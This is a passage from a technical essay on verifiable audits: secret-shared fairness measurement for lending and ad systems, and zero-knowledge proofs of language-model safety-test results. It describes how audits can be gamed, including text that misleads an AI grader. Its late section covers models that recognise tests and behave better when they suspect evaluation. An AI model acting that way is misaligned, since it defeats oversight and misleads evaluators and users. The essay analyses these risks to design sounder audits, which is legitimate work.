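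But a lender can easily avoid a limit by going to another auditor. Zero-knowledge audits make failures easy to hide, because the weights stay secret and an unsuccessful attempt leaves no public trace. The remedy is a public register that covers every auditor. The lender would have to register its commitment, the measure and the pass mark before the auditor draws the applicants. The auditor would add the verdict afterwards and record a withdrawal as a failure. Singh and colleagues similarly want every Chatbot Arena result to be published permanently. A register of audits would reveal less, because a commitment discloses nothing about the model and a verdict discloses only one bit.

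The register would have to count attempts by company, including subsidiaries, rather than by model, because a lender could resubmit a failed model without anyone knowing. Committing to the same weights with a new random number produces a commitment that looks unrelated to the old one. Once the number of attempts is public, anyone can look up the right margin in a table like the one above. A lender could still test a thousand versions privately on its own data before registering one, but the regulator has no reason to object, because the lender learns nothing from those tests about the applicants in the next audit set.

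## Measuring fairness when sensitive attributes must stay private

Registering a fairness measure before an audit doesn't help if nobody can compute it. To compute a lender's demographic parity gap, someone has to know each applicant's sex or race, and the lender often doesn't. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) explain in *Blind Justice* that applicants may not trust a company with information it could use against them, that any company storing the data can suffer a breach, and that the law may restrict collecting it. Voluntary surveys yield little data. LinkedIn runs one but knows the race of only about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*.

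Applicants could instead rely on a trusted third party to run the fairness test, but this still requires them to disclose their sensitive attributes and the lender to disclose its model's weights. Kilbertus and colleagues use secure computation to avoid both disclosures.

### Splitting an attribute into two shares

Let $z$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The applicant's browser picks a random number $r$ between 0 and $2^{64}-1$. It sends $r$ to the regulator and $z - r$ to the lender, wrapping around at $2^{64}$. Either share alone is just a random number, but the two add up to $z$.

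Here are six applicants, with numbers that wrap around at 100 to keep them short. Nobody but the applicant sees the second column.

| Applicant | $z$ | Regulator's share | Lender's share | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 | Approved |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 | Approved |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 86 | Refused |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 40 | Approved |
| 5 | 1 | 91 | 10 | Refused |
| 6 | 0 | 44 | 56 | Refused |

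The regulator's shares add up to 329, which wraps around to 29, and the lender's add up to 274, which wraps around to 74. The sum of 29 and 74 is 103, which wraps around to 3, so there are three women. For the three approved applicants, the totals are 79 and 22, which add up to 101 and wrap around to 1, so one of the three is a woman. The lender has therefore approved one of three women and two of three men, and the two sides have exchanged only totals.

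This is easy because both sides know who was approved. In *Blind Justice*, neither side knows this, because only the lender has the weights and only the regulator has the applicants' other data, such as income. The decisions are therefore secret too, and multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance. Both parties learn whether the model passed, but the regulator never sees the weights and the lender never sees the test data. Applicants who don't want the regulator to see their income can split it as well, which about doubles the computation.

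The protocol also computes a hash of the certified model and gives it to the regulator. Customers can later use the hash to challenge a decision, as in South and colleagues' scheme.

### Running times and the trust assumption

Kilbertus and colleagues tested logistic regression on five datasets, with both parties simulated on a laptop. They also used the protocol to train fair models from scratch.

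| Dataset | Records | Certification | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 16,384 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| German Credit | 512 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| New York police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

These times leave out the preparation of the random numbers. Certification is also fast partly because it doesn't count approvals. It checks a stand-in that needs no comparisons with a cut-off:

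$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\,\langle w, x_i\rangle\right| \leq c.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the share of women, $\langle w, x_i\rangle$ is applicant $i$'s score, and $c$ is the limit. The left side is large if women's scores differ a lot from men's. But as with FairZK's bound, a lender can reduce the left side by shrinking the weights, without changing any decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues noticed that one of their own training methods met the limit this way. A regulator should insist on counting approvals, even though this takes longer.

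The security proof assumes that the lender and the regulator follow the protocol and don't collude. If they pooled their shares, they could learn everyone's sex. Assuming that they follow the protocol is the bigger problem in an audit, because a lender can cheat without knowing anything about the applicants. Suppose the lender changes its share for applicant 2 in the table from 18 to 19. The totals would then show four women, two of them approved, and two men, one of them approved, so the gap would disappear. Tags like those in OATH would expose the change but require more computation.

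Later systems improve on different parts of this. OATH handles neural networks and dishonest lenders, but the lender sees the sensitive attribute. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) uses shares to monitor hiring systems already in use, and a trusted third party holds the second share. Its fairness measures need only additions, multiplications by known numbers and comparisons, though it has to approximate divisions.

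### Noise in the published figure

Even a perfectly secure computation can leak through its result. If an audit reports 81 approved women, and a second audit with one more approved applicant reports 82, everyone knows that applicant's sex. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

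$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

One person changes a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1 gives $\varepsilon = 1$. The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ people. In a group of 200, that shifts the approval rate by

$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{200} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The gap between two such groups, each with its own noise, has a standard deviation of 1 point. This is small compared with the luck of the draw, unless the group is tiny:

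| Group size | From noise | From sampling, at a 50% approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 7.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.07 points | 1.1 points |

A dishonest lender could also exploit the noise by running the calculation repeatedly and reporting the best result. In a group of 200, the noise raises the measured approval rate by 1.5 points or more in about 2.5% of runs, so a lender with 20 runs would have a 40% chance of at least one such increase. The two sides should therefore draw the noise jointly and only once, for instance by coin tossing as in AudiFair.

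### Meta's housing ads

Under a legal settlement, Meta measures race using estimates and noise. In June 2022, the US Justice Department alleged that Facebook's algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled, paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a new system, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

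Once enough people have seen an ad, Meta's Variance Reduction System measures the mix of ages, sexes and estimated races among them and compares it with the mix among everyone eligible to see the ad. If the two differ, the system changes how the ad competes for the next viewers (Meta, 2023).

Meta does not store its users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from health research. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

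$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')},$$

with all the numbers on the right taken from US Census tables. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that members of B are four times as likely to live in this person's ZIP code. The probability of B is then 0.6 × 4 / (0.6 × 4 + 0.4) ≈ 86%. Meta puts a person in a group if the probability is above 50%, and adds noise to the group totals.

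The settlement's "variance" is roughly the share of an ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group for the two mixes to match. (An impression is one showing of an ad.) The targets say how many housing ads must stay within 10% and within 5%. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. These are the results for ads with at least 300 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* of October 2024:

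| Share of ads | Target | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | May–Aug. 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the separate targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly in every case, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied and had no individual records.

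Guidehouse tested the process on artificial users and ads. Meta ran the artificial data through its system 30 times, with fresh noise each time. The variance of one ad ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so the noise alone determined whether it met both limits or neither. Across all the ads, the noise had little effect on the overall result. Without it, 53.5% were within the 5% limit for estimated race, and with it, about 54.1% were.

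The cut-off for assigning a race mattered more. When Guidehouse raised it from 50% to 60%, the share of artificial ads within the 10% limit rose from 78.1% to 80.5%, while the share within the 5% limit fell from 53.5% to 52.2%. The first change, 2.4 points, is twice the 1.2-point margin by which Meta met its 10% target for race in late 2023. Guidehouse considers 50% reasonable and in line with common practice, but a result that close to the target depends partly on the cut-off.

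The artificial data also led Meta to find a sampling fault. Its system was supposed to sample up to 6,000 users a day to measure the eligible audience for each ad, but in late 2023 about one in ten samples had fewer than three quarters of the requested users. Guidehouse estimated the effect and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the measure itself, drawing on an evaluation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. If 100 men see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. Meta can also reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group, which helps nobody. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets with small ads alone. A zero-knowledge proof of the settlement's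 figures would not fix any of these problems.

Meta now also applies the system to employment and credit ads, according to Ebadolahi. When the Justice Department agreed to the targets, it announced that court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest of which covers the period to August 2024.

### Two teams at LinkedIn

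Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn describe a system that the company now uses to test its ranking algorithms. The system also relies on BISG but never assigns anyone to a group. The secure computation is between two teams inside LinkedIn, a testing team that handles the race estimates and a product team that holds the results of the algorithm under test.

1. The testing team computes the probabilities for each member and combines them with the survey answers. Before doing so, it replaces 5.26% of the answers with random wrong ones, so that nobody can be sure what a member said. It also lowers the highest probabilities a little, so that survey answers don't stand out from estimates.
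2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs in turn, with a method that gives the same result in either order. They can then match their records without reading the IDs, which they delete afterwards.
3. The product team encrypts its test values so that others can add them up and multiply them by known numbers without decrypting them. The testing team uses this to weight each value by the race probabilities.
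4. The product team decrypts only the group totals.

If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to group $j$, and $v_i$ is the test value, the result for group $j$ is

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}.$$

The testing team multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same random number before sharing them. The random number cancels when the product team divides, so the product team learns the average but not the original totals.

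An earlier report, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), introduced the design, but its demonstrations left out the encryption. The 2026 paper reports encrypted measurements of two live systems. One ranks members, and it was tested for whether Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, had to be more relevant than others to get the same rank. There was no significant sign of this in the top six ranks. The other system recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly across six racial groups.

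LinkedIn classes both results as low bias, but its criterion is lenient because it counts a difference as a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Two 95% intervals of equal width can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant at the 1% level, and a small sample makes intervals wide enough to overlap almost regardless of the gap. In the second test, every group also scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the likely cause is that the test covers only part of the US membership. It leaves out some states because of their privacy laws.

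The encryption protects members from LinkedIn's staff. It gives an outsider no evidence that the result is correct, because both parties work for the company being tested and nothing proves that the product team entered the real test values.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

Suppose a lender has equally many applicants in two districts. In the north, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B, and in the south the shares are reversed. The auditor knows only which district each applicant lives in. It can label everyone with the more likely group, as Meta does, or count each northern applicant as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B, as LinkedIn does.

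| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By race: approves 60% of A and 40% of B in each district | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| By address: approves 60% in the north and 40% in the south | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

In the first row, the lender approves 56% of northern applicants and 44% of southern ones. Labels understate the gap between the groups because each labelled group contains people from the other. Probabilities understate it more because they divide each district's average between the groups and miss the difference between the groups within the district. In the second row, the labels overstate the gap because they count the 20% of A who live in the south, and are refused more often, as members of B.

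The auditor could not distinguish the lender in the first row from one that approved 56% of applicants in the north and 44% in the south without regard to race, which would have a true gap of 7.2 points. Those two approval rates are compatible with any gap from 52 points in favour of A to 28 points in favour of B. Neither better cryptography nor more applicants would narrow this range.

Surnames improve the estimates, but the same problem remains wherever the lender treats people of different races with similar names and addresses differently. The remedy is to ask some people their race directly, and the sample has to be random. LinkedIn's 6% were volunteers, and it tried to correct for that statistically. The corrected figures had the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate. A regulator could instead ask a few thousand randomly chosen applicants and collect their answers as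 secret shares.

### Private attributes in a zero-knowledge proof

The simplest way to get attributes into a proof is to have the lender commit to them along with the queries, as Franzese and colleagues do in OATH, but this hides them only from the auditor. Standard tools can hide them from the lender as well. Each applicant commits to $z_i$ with a random number $\rho_i$ as

$$C_i = g^{z_i} h^{\rho_i},$$

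where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. The applicant then splits both $z_i$ and $\rho_i$ into shares for the lender and the regulator. Multiplying the commitments of all approved applicants gives

$$\prod_{i\ \text{approved}} C_i = g^{\sum z_i}\, h^{\sum \rho_i},$$

which is a commitment to the number of approved women. The regulator sends the lender the totals of its shares. The lender adds its own totals, does the same for all applicants together, and proves in zero knowledge that the resulting gap is below the threshold. It learns how many women it approved but not which applicants they are. If it had added 1 to a share, as in the example with six applicants, its total would no longer match the commitment and the proof would fail.

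The regulator must know who was approved, and the lender must still show that the certified model made the decisions, for instance with OATH's spot checks. Each applicant must also prove that $z_i$ is 0 or 1, because otherwise one applicant could set it to 1,000 and be counted as a thousand women.

A commitment only stops people from changing the attributes later; it doesn't show that the attributes are true. For sex or age, a civil registry could sign each person's commitment after checking its records. Race usually has no such registry, so the best evidence is what people say about themselves. If race is estimated instead, a proof could show that the model's owner applied the Census tables correctly, but the estimate could still be wrong. The lender shouldn't supply the attributes, because it has the most to gain from false ones.

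Voluntary answers can mislead even if every one is true. *Co-designing for Compliance* warns of bias if willingness to share data depends on the attribute or on the hiring outcome. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women (4,000 of 10,000). If 80% of the approved women give their sex but only 40% of the refused women do, the data contains 3,200 approved women and 2,400 refused women, an approval rate of 57%. If men's willingness doesn't depend on the outcome, the gap appears to be 3 points instead of 20.

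*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) lists three of the main difficulties of using such protocols: winning the trust of different demographic groups, finding a third party that people trust, and explaining the protocol well enough for meaningful consent. A regulator can remove part of the bias by having applicants submit their shares with the application, before they know the decision.

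## Proving test results of a confidential language model

An audit proof for a lending model only has to count approvals and refusals. To test whether a language model is safe, an evaluator gives it prompts, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and judges the text it writes in reply. The owner could commit to the weights and prove that each reply came from them, but until recently language models were too large for this. In South and colleagues' experiments, proving one token from a model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes.

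In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. The company built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as protection for users, who otherwise can't tell whether a reply came from the model they chose or from a cheaper or tampered-with substitute. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that independent evaluators similarly can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

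### How FlashProve works

FlashProve has three stages:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. It does this once per model, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. After answering a request, the provider runs it again and records every step, including the matrix multiplications and the rounding. From this record it produces a proof that the steps used the committed weights and led to the reply.
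3. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes an ordinary processor and no access to the weights.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that the provider can produce without exchanging messages with the user. Anyone can therefore check it later, whereas OATH's proofs convince only the auditor who took part. FlashProve's proof hides the weights and all intermediate results but not the model's architecture. Like zkCNN, FlashProve uses the sumcheck protocol, which it runs about 2,000 times per proof according to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026). The proof's security depends on a hash function, so it should withstand quantum computers.

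Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to specialised blocks called experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves the calculations of only the experts that ran. It also proves that the router picked the right ones. Without this second proof, a provider could send tokens to whichever expert gave a convenient answer.

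The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, far more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them a few layers at a time, so it needs only one H100.

### Speed and size

The most detailed press account of the technical report, 孙's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), compares FlashProve with VerInf, the only earlier system to have produced a proof for the same model:

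| | VerInf | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark (a desktop computer) | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Proving about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or 9.3 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

杨 reports a 5,500-fold speed-up, which seems to be 14.3 hours divided by 9.3 seconds. Part of the speed-up comes from the faster hardware. The hardware contributes much less to the smaller proofs and faster verification, which matter more to an auditor, who would otherwise need most of a day to check one reply.

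Batching raises throughput because the requests in a batch share part of the work of checking the weights. A batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second but are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte GPU, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). The one-time commitment takes about 39 minutes.

Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests through vLLM, a program for serving language models, and about 94 times as much at the highest load tested. But this comparison covers only input processing. Generating a reply one token at a time normally takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead on a complete test run would be lower.

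Either figure is too high for proving every reply to a customer, but not for proving the results of a test. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proofs of inference used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference, and that the gap has narrowed over the past two years.

### The cost of 1,000 test prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 safety prompts, and each prompt and its reply together fill FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, proving them takes

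$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}024}{110} \approx 9{,}300 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 2.6 GPU-hours, and produces about 19 gigabytes of proofs.

However, each proof in the main test checked only the first token of the reply, confirming that the committed model gave it the highest score. One token is enough for a multiple-choice question, but a safety test usually has to judge a whole reply. If every token needed its own proof, replies of 363 tokens would raise the total to about 940 GPU-hours.

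A language model that reads a finished text computes its prediction for every position at once, so a single pass over the prompt and reply is enough to check that each token was the model's first choice given everything before it. The researchers also tested this, and 孙 reports no measurable increase in proving time. The proofs checked about 39.1 reply tokens per second. If those batches also took 223 seconds, each request had about 363 reply tokens, and the prompt took up the rest of the 1,024.

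The estimate of 2.6 GPU-hours holds for whole replies, as long as the prompts and replies fit the limit. The estimate of 19 gigabytes holds only if proofs of whole replies are no larger than proofs of single tokens. If a rented H100 costs $3 an hour, proving the suite costs about $8. Verification takes 4.7 hours if the auditor checks the proofs one after another with 24 threads. A single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so checking 24 proofs at a time could cut this to as little as 15 minutes.

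FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, about 750 words including any instructions from the provider, is a much bigger obstacle than its price. Many current models write far more than that in reasoning before they answer, and a test on a software task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. FlashProve can therefore handle a suite of short questions but not the tests that matter most for models that act on their own.

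Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it, according to Сизов's *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (2026).

### Machine-checked security

Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team also wrote the main security claims (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean files make up about 95% of the published material, according to 杨.

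An auditor doesn't have to read all of this, because a computer checks the proofs. But a person still has to read the statements being proved and decide whether they mean the right thing. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match exactly.

FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean and is slow, but Lean guarantees that the program accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ and is meant for daily use. Pogorelec notes that the two agreed on every test proof. This is encouraging, but a cheating provider would look for an unusual proof that exploits a bug in the C++ program. An auditor could run the Lean program on a random sample of the proofs, or on all of them if a lot depends on the result.

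The software that produces the proofs has no such guarantee, which is a greater risk for the owner than for the auditor. Soundness has to hold whatever software the prover uses, so a bug in the proving software shouldn't get a false claim accepted, but it could leak information about the weights.

### From proved replies to a proved score

A safety score depends on more than the weights. For prompt $q_i$, the model's reply $a_i$ and the final score are

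$$a_i = \mathrm{Reply}(w, s, q_i, r_i), \qquad \text{score} = R\big(G(q_1, a_1), \dots, G(q_n, a_n)\big),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), $r_i$ is the randomness used in writing the reply, $G$ is the grader that judges each reply, and $R$ is the rule that combines the judgments. FlashProve's tests cover the left-hand equation for replies without randomness. If the owner can choose any of the other parts after seeing the results, it can improve its score without proving anything false.

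Prompt selection should follow commit-sample-prove, but the evaluator should also publish a hash of the test suite before the owner commits to its model. The evaluator reveals the prompts only after the owner's commitment. The hash then shows that the evaluator didn't swap in harder or easier prompts once it knew which model it was testing. If the suite is a large pool, a public randomness beacon can pick 1,000 prompts from it.

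If the model passes all 1,000 prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate $p$ on prompts from that pool is at most about 0.3%, the value that solves $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$. This average rate is less informative than it would be for loans, because people who want dangerous help can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

Human testers can do the same. FlashProve suits them well because the provider makes the proofs afterwards, so they can attack the model over several rounds, adapting each prompt to the previous reply, before asking for proofs. The provider must agree beforehand to prove every exchange, or it could withhold proofs of the embarrassing ones.

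Anthropic also suggests proving that a model tried something and failed. For instance, a software developer could prove that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in an update without finding any. With the current limit, this would take about a thousand separate attempts, none of which could cover much code. The prompts matter too, since a developer who wants a clean result could ask the model to look in the wrong place.

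### System prompts

A provider could pass many safety tests by adding a system prompt that tells the model to refuse anything doubtful, and then remove it for customers. The weights would be the same in both cases. The audit statement therefore has to include the system prompt, and customers need a way to confirm that it is still in use.

Accounting for the system prompt is easy if it is public, since whoever checks a FlashProve proof needs the whole input anyway. A provider that wants to keep the prompt secret would have to commit to it and hide it in the proof, like the weights. Many providers also run separate filters that block dangerous requests or replies. If a model passes the test only with its filters, the provider has to commit to them as well.

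### Sampling and rounding

Language models usually choose each token at random, favoring more likely ones. An owner that controls this randomness can rerun the model until it gives a safe reply. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 30% of the time on each test prompt. With ten tries per prompt, the chance that all ten replies are harmful is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so the owner could almost certainly present 1,000 safe replies with valid proofs. To prevent this, a randomness beacon should supply the random numbers after the owner has committed, and the proof should show that the model used them.

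FlashProve's test avoids the problem by always taking the highest-scoring token, but that can hide harmful behaviour. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the refusing token has a probability of 70%, the model will refuse every prompt in the test, but customers who get randomly chosen tokens will receive a harmful reply 30% of the time.

The arithmetic is another source of differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services don't reliably give the same reply twice, even when the model always takes the most likely token. FlashProve proves the computation of an integer-only version of the model, which the researchers made from published 4-bit weights. A provider serving an ordinary version would sometimes produce a different token when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If the two versions agreed on 99.9%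 of tokens, a 363-token reply would be identical only about 70% of the time, and if they agreed on 99%, under 3% of the time.

As with Kang and colleagues' rounded networks, the proved score applies only to the integer version of the model. If the owner also serves that version to the public, the 366 random spot checks would take about an hour on one H100 GPU.

Token-DiFR, developed by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, is a less compute-intensive check that allows for small numerical differences. It compares a provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. But for a confidential model, someone other than the provider would have to hold the weights.

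### Proving the grader

For a multiple-choice test, the grader only compares each reply with the right answer. For free text, it is often another language model with instructions for recognising harmful replies. If the auditor may read the replies, it can run the grader itself, and FlashProve's proofs are enough. If the grader's weights are public and the replies can be published, anyone can repeat the grading.

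The owner may want to hide the replies, though. Competitors could train copycat models on them, and a reply that fails a biological weapons test may be dangerous to publish. To keep the replies secret, the owner has to run the grader and prove that run too. Each reply is then a secret value in two proofs, as the output of the tested model and as the input of the grader. With a grader as large as Maverick, the proving time would roughly double, to about 5 GPU-hours. The grader's instructions, the prompt and the reply would have to fit into 1,024 tokens together.

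The owner shouldn't know the grader before committing to its model, because the owner could otherwise train the model to write harmful replies that this grader accepts. The evaluator can commit to the grader along with the prompts and reveal both together.

A proof that the grader ran correctly shows that it returned "safe", but the grader can still be wrong. If it misses half of all harmful replies, a true failure rate of 2% is measured as 1%. A reply can also contain text designed to mislead the grader, such as a false statement that a safety team has approved it. People should therefore read a random sample of the replies the grader passed. If the replies are too sensitive for the evaluator to keep, it could read the sample under supervision on the owner's premises.

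### Tool calls and the final count

Many models can now search the web, run programs or send messages during a task, and the results become part of the model's input. A proof of inference shows how the model responded to a search result, but not that the result was real. For example, an owner could test whether its model steals passwords in a simulation that contains none. The evaluator should run the tools itself or have whoever runs them sign each result. Running the test inside an enclave is another option.

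Finally, the evaluator has to fix the rule for combining results. Suppose it tries each of 1,000 prompts ten times, and the model fails once on each of 20 prompts. The failure rate is 0.2% per attempt, but 2% of the prompts produced at least one harmful reply. For requests that people can easily repeat, the second figure is more useful. The rule must also count a missing proof as a failure, or the owner could leave out the worst replies and blame a technical fault.

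### Generated text or fixed text

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves whole replies and, like FlashProve, checks the finished text instead of repeating the slower process of writing it. The paper tests two much smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and Google's Gemma 3. On one machine, DeepProve handles about 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3, so 1,000 replies of 363 tokens would take about 70 hours. Spreading the work over several machines raises its top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

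*zkLLMPoT* is designed specifically for audits. The auditor first fixes a measure and a range of acceptable scores. The audit then runs in the commit-sample-prove order, except that the auditor chooses the test texts instead of drawing them at random. Instead of letting the model write a reply, the owner proves how likely the model finds a reply that the auditor has written. The usual measure is the loss

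$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} m_{i+1} \log p_w(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, $p_w$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the prompt. In a safety test, the text could be a dangerous request followed by a refusal. If the refusal has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.684 and the loss is 0.38.

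This method needs neither a grader nor random sampling, which removes two of the difficulties above. It also captures probabilities that can't be seen in a single reply. But a high loss doesn't mean that a model is unsafe, because the model may refuse in different words. A low loss still leaves some risk. In the example, the model would write something else 32% of the time, and the score doesn't show whether that would be another refusal or instructions. The method works better for questions with a few fixed answers than for open requests.

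The same system can prove that a model scores better than an earlier committed version. A regulator that ordered an owner to make its model safer could use this to check for progress without seeing either version.

| System | Tested models | What it proves | Proving speed | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Each token of a reply was the model's first choice | 39 reply tokens per second | 17 s |
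| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | All tokens of a reply | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Four model families, up to 13 billion parameters | A score on texts chosen by the auditor | 41 to 131 s at a length of 512 tokens | Under 0.5 s |

The times for *zkLLMPoT* come from benchmarks of the main operations in a language model, not from complete audits, so the real times would be longer. At 131 seconds per text for the largest model, 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours.

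### Models that recognise tests

Even if the owner proves every part of the score, the model may behave better in the test than with customers. In South and colleagues' Volkswagen scenario, the owner swaps the model after the test. A language model can produce the same effect without a swap, and possibly without the owner's knowledge, if it behaves better when the wording of a prompt suggests a test. The weights stay the same, so the commitment, the proofs and any later spot checks are all valid.

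Current models do notice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.)

The figure shows that an evaluator can't assume this model mistakes a test for real use. It doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result, and it doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of test, such as short questions about chemistry. To interpret the figure, an auditor would need to know how often the model has the same thought in ordinary conversations. If that were also 96%, the model couldn't tell tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests would probably be a good guide to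 its behaviour in use.

If it can tell them apart, a good score may mean very little. Suppose a model never gives harmful replies when it suspects a test, but gives them to half of all dangerous requests when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the audit and 10% of real use, the failure rates are

$$0.04 \times 50\% = 2\% \text{ in the audit}, \qquad 0.9 \times 50\% = 45\% \text{ in use}.$$

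The owner could prove the 2% in zero knowledge, and it would be correct.

An auditor could ask for a separate score on the cases in which the model's written reasoning never mentions a test. In a suite of 1,000, that might be only 40 cases. If the model behaved well in all 40, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The model might also have recognized a test in some of the 40 without mentioning it. The Institute found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, and that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

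A better remedy is to test the model on customers' past exchanges. As in OATH, the auditor could pick some at random and ask for proofs and grades, so the model would have no separate test to recognise. This requires customers' consent or a grader that works on hidden text, and the audit would come too late to prevent the first harm.

Dangerous requests are also rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and finding 100 would require searching about a million. An evaluator could instead start from real conversations and change only the request, so that the rest still looks like ordinary use. The evaluator should then check how often the model still treats the conversation as a possible test, and publish that number next to the proved score.

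## Enclaves, secure computation and supervised access compared with proofs

An evaluator who spends months writing realistic test conversations may be able to use them in only one zero-knowledge audit. The model's owner sees every prompt, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof.

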